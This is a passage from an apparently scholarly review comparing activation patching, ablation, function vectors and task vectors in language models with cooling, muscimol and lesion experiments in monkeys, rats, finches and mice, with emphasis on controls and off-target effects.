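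This takes about as much compute as four runs. The estimate is decent for small changes, such as replacing the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. Nanda suggests using it to find candidates and then patching those properly.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads on the IOI task in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In three Qwen2.5 models, removing a single head eliminated more than 80% of the logit difference, while the same loss in three Pythia models required removing two to five heads. Removing a random head from the middle layers of the Qwen models did no damage. Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to a design in which groups of heads share part of their calculations, though the families also differ in their training. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head was in the first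 layer, and removing that layer's heads also nearly abolished factual recall. Those heads may supply something that many tasks need, rather than something specific to IOI.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied models of up to 405 billion parameters. The models read stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, then report what one character believes a container holds. In one experiment on Llama-3-70B, the right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in a second story. The team copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. In those earlier layers, the activation evidently carried a pointer to a place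 in the story, which the model had not yet used to look up the drink.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the team suppressed its "Texas" features and activated "California" features, it answered "Sacramento". They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) extends patching to models that process images, using the same clean, corrupted and patched runs.

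Experiments on larger models still need controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cases where a suggestion in the prompt had changed a model's answer. Patching three early heads thought to read the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 of these changes, but patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. Without this comparison, the effect would have looked far more specific to the three chosen heads than it was.

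### What a physiologist can't do

An intervention on a model can change exactly one attention head's output at one token position, as the patches in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) do. Overwriting an activation with its own value provides a perfect sham control, because it leaves the model's answer unchanged.

An experimenter can also repeat a trial on a model exactly, apart from tiny rounding differences. This removes the need to subtract the drift that occurs as an animal tires or loses interest in its juice reward, which Ma and colleagues did using sham sessions. The experimenter still needs many prompts to show that a result holds beyond one sentence.

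The biggest advantage of working with a model is that a researcher can put a normal signal back. A physiologist can rewarm area 46, but then all of its activity returns at once. Nobody can keep it cold while sending the superior colliculus the "away" signal it would normally receive, or while holding a neighbouring area at its usual level of activity. Holding a neighbouring area steady would have helped explain Hussein's strangest result, in which cooling area 46 impaired prosaccades and cooling area 9/46d as well restored them. If the two areas were heads in a model, a researcher could ablate the first, freeze the second at its normal output and see whether prosaccades recovered. If they did, the errors would have come from the second area's abnormal response to losing the first.

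## Attention heads that carry a task rule

A language model can follow a rule that nobody has stated. For example, it can continue "hot" with "cold" after a list of opposites and with "chaud" after a list of French translations. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two rules must be in its activations. Several teams have looked for the attention heads that carry this information, much as physiologists looked in the frontal cortex for the rule a monkey was following.

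### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many lists of antonyms and averaged its residual stream at the last token. They then gave it a single word with no examples and added this average at layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

Next they searched for the heads responsible, in three steps:

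1. For each task, average every head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples.
2. Prepare prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer show the rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A head's score is its average effect over all tasks and prompts:

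$$\text{effect}(a) = \text{mean}\left[\,P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a \leftarrow \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})\,\right]$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt and $y$ is the correct answer. Because $\bar{a}_t$ averages over many different queries, it can carry information about the task but very little about the answer to any particular query.

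The team kept the 10 highest-scoring heads of GPT-J's 448, and 100 heads in the much larger Llama 2 70B. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}_t$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model had a large effect on accuracy, averaged here over six tasks:

| Model | Query alone | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
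|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The team tested only queries that each model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Choosing particular heads clearly helped, since adding the average of the whole residual stream, as in the first test, brought GPT-J to only 9.5% accuracy on queries without examples.

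The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added it writes "tous les jours". Adding a vector in the late layers has far less effect. The vector therefore seems to start a computation in the layers that follow, which produces the French words.

### Task vectors

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried to separate working out a rule from applying it. Their prompts ended with a query and an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". At a layer partway through the model, they copied the whole residual stream at the last arrow, then inserted it at the same layer in a run that contained only a new query and an arrow. The copy came from a prompt with an unrelated query, so it couldn't contain the answer to the new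 one. On 18 tasks, models of up to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples present. Without the inserted vector, they kept only 10–20%.

So the vector can be enough when the examples are gone. In normal use the examples are still in the prompt, and later layers might work out the rule from them again. To check this, the team left examples of one rule in the prompt and inserted the vector for another:

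| Rule in the examples | Rule in the vector | Accuracy on the examples' rule, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's rule, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly followed the inserted rule, although the examples in the prompt still demonstrated the other one. But the insertion overwrote everything the model had gathered at the last arrow up to that layer. The result shows that later layers make little direct use of the examples. Earlier layers must use them to produce the vector that was copied.

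### A rule or a set of likely answers

A vector could change a model's answers without specifying a rule. English antonyms and French translations are different sets of words, so a vector that only favoured French words might often turn "cold" into "chaud". The antisaccade task avoids this problem because both of its rules use the same set of eye movements.

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors work by favouring a set of likely answers. They constructed new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals. For naming capital cities, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Favouring likely answers therefore explains much of the effect for capitals but very little for antonyms.

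Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated the two contributions of attention heads in classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". Some heads push the model towards the set of possible labels, while others push it towards the correct label over the alternatives. Only the second effect amounts to following a rule as in the antisaccade task, where a monkey must choose the correct direction as well as know that the options are left and right.

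Other experiments use different rules with the same possible answers. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a model continues three-token patterns in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Patching activations between the two kinds of prompt identified a group of heads whose outputs were similar whenever the rule was the same, whichever tokens filled the pattern. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) used number rules whose answers were always "A" or "B" and found that some rule-sensitive heads work against the correct answer. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

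### Ablating the heads

Inserting a vector tests whether the heads' output is sufficient. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether models need these heads by ablating them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The paper compared these heads with induction heads, which copy earlier text and had been the leading explanation of in-context learning.

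Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The function-vector score followed the procedure of Todd and colleagues. The induction score measured how much attention the head paid, in a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence. They took the top 1–20% of heads on each score and replaced each head's output with its average. They then tested the models on 19 tasks not used in the scoring, with ten examples in each prompt.

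In the first round, ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads did more damage than ablating random heads, and ablating function-vector heads did the most. The top 2% of heads on one score rarely included any from the top 2% on the other, and in seven of the models they had none in common. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models the top heads on each score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating a large share of the heads with high induction scores therefore removed many function-vector heads too.

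The second round dealt with this by leaving intact the heads that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the two groups widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either group had similar effects.

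This control convincingly shows that most of the apparent effect of induction heads in larger models came from heads that are also function-vector heads. But the comparison between the two groups favors function-vector heads. They are selected for their ability to restore correct answers to queries that follow examples, which is nearly what the test measures, whereas induction heads are selected for where they attend in random text.

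The effect of ablation also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier work measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Changes during training may explain why heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, while Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

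### Rules given as instructions

A prompt can also state the rule, as in "The antonym of push is". The evidence is mixed on whether the same heads carry the rule however the prompt conveys it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and found that they came from heads that only partly overlapped with those for examples.

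Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of head and found much more overlap between instruction prompts and example prompts. They converted each head's output directly into words and kept the heads whose top words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output translates to "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

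Patching the heads' average outputs into a bare query recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples worked about equally well, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, didn't have the same effect. The team multiplied the outputs by a scaling factor, so the figures may exaggerate what the heads do at normal strength. Moderately amplifying the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but amplifying them too much made it just repeat the word "Python".

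Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied when an instruction takes effect in the OLMo-2 models. Each prompt gave an instruction, such as to name an animal's typical colour or say whether it can fly, and then a query. The team copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token into a filler token before a query with no instruction, and the right answer moved up the model's ranking. A token can't draw on later tokens, so the model must have formed the copied representation before it processed the query.

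Copying two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The layers behave somewhat like the AND arrangement, in which each part does little without the other. Patching one layer at a time would therefore underestimate each layer's contribution.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) produced the most complete switch between rules, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, and reported it in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Each prompt listed three numbered facts about whether links between made-up names were present, then asked about Fact 1 or Fact 2. The possible answers were the same two letters under both rules. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's early activations for the two questions and used it to push a run from one rule towards the other, without changing the text.

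In both models, this edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required opposite answers, and left the answer correct on all 512 where they required the same one. Random edits changed none of the 1,024 answers, so disturbing the early layers wasn't enough to switch an answer.

The edit also changed how later heads worked. In Gemma, the share of one late head's response that depended on Fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points, although the question still asked about Fact 1. But restoring that head's original output while leaving the edit in place reversed only 1.6% of the shift in the answer. Restoring an earlier head reversed 1.1%, and the corresponding figures for Qwen were 1.4% and 0.6%. These heads respond to the rule, but neither is the only part of the model that carries it.

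The edit covered the part of the question that named the fact and every position after it, so later layers had no access to an unedited version of the instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that the model failed to use an instruction that was still available.

### The monkey and the model side by side

The main parts of the two kinds of experiment correspond roughly as follows:

| | Monkey | Language model |
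|---|---|---|
| Remembered rule | Nothing on the screen shows the rule | A bare query with an inserted vector |
| Visible rule | A coloured spot shows the rule | Examples or an instruction in the prompt |
| Switch of rule | The old response stops earning a drink | A new prompt, or a vector for another rule |
| Sham session | The pumps run without coolant | The researcher overwrites an activation with its own value |
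| Control site | The researcher cools a different area | The researcher ablates random heads |

An ordinary prompt with examples doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two rows. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, as the monkey infers it from its rewards, but the examples remain available, like the coloured spot. Only a run like that of Hendel and colleagues, which uses a bare query and an inserted vector, has no evidence of the rule in its text.

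Rule switching is also less comparable between monkeys and models. The monkeys had to give up a rule that had been working, and they tested alternatives on their own. *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* reports that they often tried the easier "toward" rule near the end of an "away" block, then returned to "away" when they got no drink. A researcher usually changes a model's rule by starting a new prompt, so the model has no old rule to abandon.

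Yang, Li and colleagues used an ambiguous example that comes closer to a conflict between rules. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer is the maker, "Dodge". But North Korea is both the maker and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, and the model answered "America". Compared with unambiguous prompts, prompts of this kind activated the heads for "maker" less strongly and the heads for "country" more strongly.

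A sham ablation changes nothing in the model, so it can't show how much damage any ablation as large as the real one would do. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ablated random heads, and Mohapatra and Bassett used random edits.

### A prompt that stays readable

The most serious problem with the comparison is memory. In the uncued task, a monkey can't see its last reward again, so it must remember the rule from one trial to the next. A model's attention heads can draw on the examples or the instruction again for every new token, so the model doesn't have to keep the rule active between tokens.

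In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters a series of examples in a "Q:" and "A:" format, and extracted vectors from the tokens that recur in every example. Vectors from the colon just before an answer restored the task on a query without examples. For most tasks, vectors from the other recurring tokens restored almost nothing. Yet a simple classifier could tell from any of these tokens which of 14 tasks the examples showed, with almost perfect accuracy.

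So information about the rule persists, but a form that can produce the right answer seems to appear only when the model is about to respond. When a prompt called for several different operations in a row, the vector from the first colon usually supported only the first operation. By contrast, the activity of neurons in a monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex continues to differ by rule between trials.

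Li and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, whose models formed a usable representation of an instruction before the query. The two teams used different models and kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues also patched one token and one layer at a time, which they acknowledge could miss a rule spread over several tokens or layers. If layers work together as Bigoulaeva and colleagues report, some of the tokens that seemed inert may carry a usable rule.

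When Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads, all ten examples were still in the prompt, so the models' errors didn't come from having to remember a rule after its examples were gone. The errors resemble Koval's results from trials in which the coloured spot stayed on. When area 46 was cooled, activity in the superior colliculus almost stopped differing between the two rules, although the monkey could still see which one applied. On this evidence, function-vector heads are better candidates for turning the examples into a usable rule, or passing that rule on, than for holding it over time.

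## Effects beyond the part that was silenced

When cooling area 46 makes a monkey break a rule, or ablating function-vector heads makes a language model give wrong answers, attributing the failure to the silenced part requires premise 1, that the intervention acts only on its target. Control injections beside the target can show that a drug stayed in place, but not that the rest of the brain kept working normally. Brain regions constantly excite and inhibit one another, so a region that suddenly loses part of its usual input may fail at its own job, even if it needed no information from the silenced region to do that job.

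### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) looked for off-target effects by silencing two regions that animals can lose permanently and still keep the skill being tested.

In one experiment, rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements to get the timing right. The same laboratory had already found that rats keep this skill after losing motor cortex, the part of the cortex most directly involved in movement. The team then injected 100 nanolitres of muscimol into the forelimb area of motor cortex in five rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. They alternated muscimol days with saline days and kept each test to 10 minutes so that the rats had little chance to learn to compensate.

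Muscimol distorted the paw movements and sharply reduced the share of trials on which the interval came within 20% of the target (p < 0.001). One rat did so badly at the usual dose that the team cut the drug's concentration from 25 to 1 millimolar, but the rat's performance still suffered. The team later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, and ten days afterward, with no practice in between, the rat performed as it had before.

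The drug probably silenced less tissue than the lesion destroyed, so the amount of tissue affected is unlikely to explain this difference. The lesions removed more than 23 mm³. Earlier studies had injected ten times the volume of muscimol, at lower concentrations, and affected about 4 to 14 mm³.

Activating motor cortex also disrupted the skill. In five other rats, the team used light to stimulate it for 50 ms or 1 second, starting at the first lever press. This impaired the rats' timing and paw movements, although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat. Otchy and colleagues suggest that any sudden change in motor cortex disturbs the deeper movement structures that receive its output. They couldn't check this in rats, because nobody knew which circuits control the lever sequence. The circuit for birdsong is much better known.

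### How silencing Nif disrupts a song

An adult male zebra finch sings a fixed sequence of syllables. Researchers believe a cluster of neurons called HVC generates the song's timing. HVC receives excitatory input from another cluster, Nif (nucleus interface).

Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were close to the originals. The team then injected muscimol into Nif on both sides in five other birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded. The songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC, and syllable lengths were distributed much as in birds without HVC.

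The drug could have leaked from Nif into HVC. To test this, the team injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, which was closer to HVC, and the song didn't change. In two birds, a third of the dose inside Nif had much the same effect as the full dose. The muscimol was therefore acting on Nif. (An earlier attempt by other researchers to silence Nif in adult birds had produced no obvious effect. Otchy and colleagues regard that result as tentative, partly because the volume injected was uncertain.)

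If silencing Nif makes HVC fail, HVC should also fail just after a lesion and then recover. Birds don't usually sing for a day or two after surgery, which is when this would happen. The team therefore implanted electrodes in advance, then lesioned Nif on one side with an electric current while the bird was awake and singing. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds.

In these four birds, background activity in HVC on the same side immediately fell sharply. It recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, the time taken to regain roughly 63% of the loss. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were unrecognisable. In songs that the team could still match to the original, HVC's activity was similar from one song to the next but very different from its pattern before the lesion. The song was reliably back to normal by the second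 day, and by the third, HVC's activity differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif (correlations of −0.91 and −0.87 on two measures), so the current itself is unlikely to have caused the change.

### Recovery without practice

The finches and rats recovered without practising, so they can't simply have learned a new way to perform. Otchy and colleagues propose that they recovered through homeostasis, in which neurons adjust to bring their activity back to its usual level.

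To show how this could work, they simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group excites the next. Every neuron also receives a fluctuating input from Nif. Dividing the average input current by the leakiness of the cell's membrane gives the average rise in voltage that this input causes:

$$\frac{97\ \text{nA/cm}^2}{0.1\ \text{mS/cm}^2} \approx 1\ \text{mV}$$

This 1 mV is only a tenth of the gap between a model neuron's resting voltage (−60 mV) and the threshold at which it fires (−50 mV). But without it, many neurons failed to reach threshold, so activity travelled along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. The simulated neurons' thresholds then gradually fell, and the chain ran to completion again. Increasing the neurons' electrical resistance or strengthening their synapses had a similar effect.

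The model predicts that songs will slow down and break off early after a lesion, then recover, and the birds' songs did so. But the team didn't measure firing thresholds in the birds, and they accept that other mechanisms might explain the recovery.

Nif is a permissive region for singing a learned song. The bird needs Nif's activity at the moment of singing but gets no essential information from it, because HVC can produce the song without Nif after a day or two of adjustment. An instructive region would supply information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere.

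The labels apply to a region's role in a particular behaviour. Nif supplies auditory information that a young bird needs to learn its song, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence. Both regions are probably instructive for learning the behaviour, even though they are permissive for performing it once learned.

### Cooling changes distant neurons

The cooling experiments on monkeys have the same problem. Chafee and Goldman-Rakic (2000) cooled either parietal or prefrontal cortex in two monkeys and recorded from the other area (*Inactivation of Parietal and Prefrontal Cortex Reveals Interdependence of Neural Activity*). A spot appeared at one of eight positions, and the monkeys had to remember the position for three seconds and then look there in the dark.

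Chafee and Goldman-Rakic found that cooling parietal cortex significantly changed the average firing rate of 71% of 62 prefrontal neurons, and cooling prefrontal cortex did the same to 76% of 43 parietal neurons. Increases were about as common as decreases, so the distant area hadn't just lost excitation. The researchers mostly chose neurons that were clearly active during the task, so the percentages may not hold for all neurons in these areas. Their flat cooling probe also chilled much more tissue than a cryoloop does. The temperature beneath it rose by only 2.8 °C per millimetre, compared with the 10 °C or more that is assumed for loops.

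Soyuhos and colleagues cooled parietal cortex with loops and found two kinds of change in the frontal eye field. One was in the neurons' intrinsic timescale, which is how long a random rise or fall in firing tends to last. They measured it before any stimulus appeared. The neurons formed a fast group, averaging about 27 ms, and a slow group, averaging about 103 ms. Cooling lengthened the timescale by an average of 30 ms in the fast group, roughly doubling it, but by only 2 ms in the slow group. Average firing rates rose by only about one spike per second.

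Cooling also changed what the neurons signalled. Normally their activity shows the position of an object that stands out, such as a red square among green ones. During cooling, the team's measure of how well the slow group's later response indicated this position fell by 56%, compared with 20% for the fast group. The frontal eye field had therefore lost information as well as changed speed. If a monkey had then made errors in a task, either change could have caused them.

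Changes like these don't always affect behaviour. When Chafee and Goldman-Rakic cooled parietal cortex, most of the prefrontal neurons they recorded changed their firing, but the monkeys' remembered eye movements were not significantly less accurate. Cooling prefrontal cortex did make them less accurate. Premise 1, taken literally, is probably false in most silencing experiments on the brain, but that undermines the inference only if the changes elsewhere caused the errors.

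### Silencing a region for longer

Otchy and colleagues judge temporary silencing against permanent lesions, but Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, 2025) show that lesions have remote effects too. They trained mice to lick on seeing a faint striped patch, and measured the lowest contrast the mice could reliably detect. Removing primary visual cortex (V1) on one side made detection much worse the next day. The mice partly recovered over a week or so.

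Meanwhile, many neurons had died in the part of the thalamus that carries visual signals to V1, so the lasting deficit might have come from losing either V1 or those neurons. The recovery could mean either that V1 is permissive and another area had readjusted, or that V1 is instructive and the mice had learned to rely on something else.

Quintana and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in three stages, using light to silence V1 in 13 mice:

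1. For six days, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, chosen at random.
2. For the next six days, they silenced it throughout each session, which lasted about an hour.
3. They then went back to silencing it on a third of the trials.

On a transition day between stages, each method took up half of the session. V1 worked normally whenever the mice weren't being tested. The three main hypotheses make different predictions:

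| Hypothesis | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and another area readjusts to its absence | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, but the mice permanently learn to use another source | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive and the default source, with another source used only in its absence | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit returns |
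| Result | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit returned |

The light severely impaired detection in stage 1. By the first full day of stage 2, the mice had largely recovered, although V1 was still strongly suppressed. (The p-values in the figure legend would imply no recovery that day, but they match those the text gives for the transition day before, so this is probably a copying error.) The deficit had returned by the first full day of stage 3, and by the last day analysed it was as large as at the end of stage 1.

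Stage 3 is the most informative part of the experiment. The deficit returned, which counts against the possibilities that V1 was permissive or that the mice had permanently changed their method. Either could have explained the result if the mice had shown no deficit.

During stage 2, the mice's success rate in the first fifth of a session matched their rate at the end of the previous one (p = 0.82). This is evidence against one possible defense of the permissive account, that the other area did readjust during stage 2 but lost the adjustment whenever V1 was working again. If that had happened, the mice should have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

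A fifth of a session is about 11 minutes, so this check would miss an adjustment that took only a minute or two. But an adjustment that fast should have shown up on the first transition day, when the mice spent about half an hour with V1 continuously silent. Their detection did not significantly improve during that time.

This is good evidence that V1 is instructive for the task. It is less certain what the mice used instead. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced V1's activity by 76%, so they may have learned to use the remaining quarter. Mice also recovered after the team removed their V1, which suggests that other areas can do much of what the task requires.

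Hussein's coloured spot addresses the same problem differently in the antisaccade task. If cooling area 46 had left the eye-movement areas unable to function normally, as silencing Nif did to HVC, showing the monkey the rule as a colour shouldn't have helped as much as it did. This argument is weaker than a three-stage experiment, because a disturbed circuit might still work well enough for the easier, cued version of the task.

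### Deleting information and inserting it

Ablation can disturb a language model's later components in a similar way, although the model has no firing rates to readjust. Training adapted these components to the combinations of activations that normal text produces. If a researcher overwrites one activation, later components may receive an off-distribution combination, meaning one that no text would produce. Errors could then come from the strange input rather than from the loss of the ablated part's contribution.

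Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation does damage. Deletion removes information about the current prompt that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may contradict information from other components and produce an incoherent state. To find out what a component contributes, a researcher should measure only the damage from deletion.

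A toy example with invented numbers shows how much spoofing can matter. Suppose a head's output shows whether the repeated name came first or second in a sentence. The model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when this signal is correct, 50% when it is missing and 5% when it is reversed. A standard measure of error is the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

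| Head's output | Probability of right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signal | 95% | 0.05 |
| No signal | 50% | 0.69 |
| Reversed signal | 5% | 3.00 |

Removing the signal raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a random other prompt, so the signal is right half the time, giving a loss of 0.05, and reversed half the time, giving a loss of 3.00. The average loss is about 1.52. Both interventions remove the same information, but resampling raises the loss by more than twice as much because it often inserts a false signal.

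Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E_x\left[\,L\big(M_{A \leftarrow a}(x),\; M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M_{A \leftarrow a}(x)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. The constant $a$ is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain information about any particular one. The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement that ignores the prompt. This includes random replacements, because their average damage is an average over constants. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve the constant by gradient descent, a standard training method.

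Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP layer, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. By that reasoning, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

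Another method replaces the component's output with the output it gives when the names in the sentence are swapped for unrelated ones. Its damage was much closer to that of optimal ablation, which did 89% as much. The replacement fits the rest of the sentence, so it conflicts less with what other components have computed. This supports the advice to use closely matched prompts.

Optimal ablation also treats permissive and instructive parts differently. If later components need only a steady background value from a part, the best constant can supply it, and the part will seem unimportant. The remaining damage comes mostly from losing information that varies between prompts. This makes the method suitable for locating a rule, but the model may still depend on a part that shows no measured effect.

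### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Using values from real prompts doesn't guarantee a normal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose that a model's normal activations, plotted in two dimensions, fill a disc of radius $r$. Take the horizontal value from a point on the right edge, $(r, 0)$, and the vertical value from a point at the top, $(0, r)$. The patched activation is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

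$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

Each value is normal on its own, but their combination lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching of this kind will produce such states for nearly any shape, the exception being a box aligned with the axes.

They also compared normal and altered activations for three common intervention methods and found that all three moved activations away from their usual range. Some experiments go much further. Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

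An abnormal state can be harmless. If the change lies in a direction that no later computation uses, the model behaves exactly as it would have without it. The change is harmful when it activates a pathway that normal text leaves unused. The model may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. It may also change in ways the chosen test doesn't detect.

Grant and colleagues train the intervention with an added penalty for pushing activations outside their normal range. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without making the intervention less accurate. They present the method as a first step toward a solution.

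### The dispute over dormant pathways

Some of these interventions replace only one direction in a component's activation, which gives a more precise location than replacing all of it. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the model's answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

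They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden values and computes

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value $h_2$ can affect the output but is always 0.

We can run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x = 5$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would give the same output, but here $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch has used the variation in the disconnected value $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

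Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position of the names in two places between the heads that block the repeated name and the heads that copy the right one. One was an MLP layer that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the other was the residual stream, which carries the signal between those heads. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

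| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing a single direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the patch relied on a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. MLP layers are susceptible to this problem because much of their activation space is disconnected from their output. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of that space have no effect on the output.

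Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that the test would reject correct explanations. In the tiny network, $h_3$ is the correct direction, but part of it is also disconnected from the output. When they remove that part and patch along what remains, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

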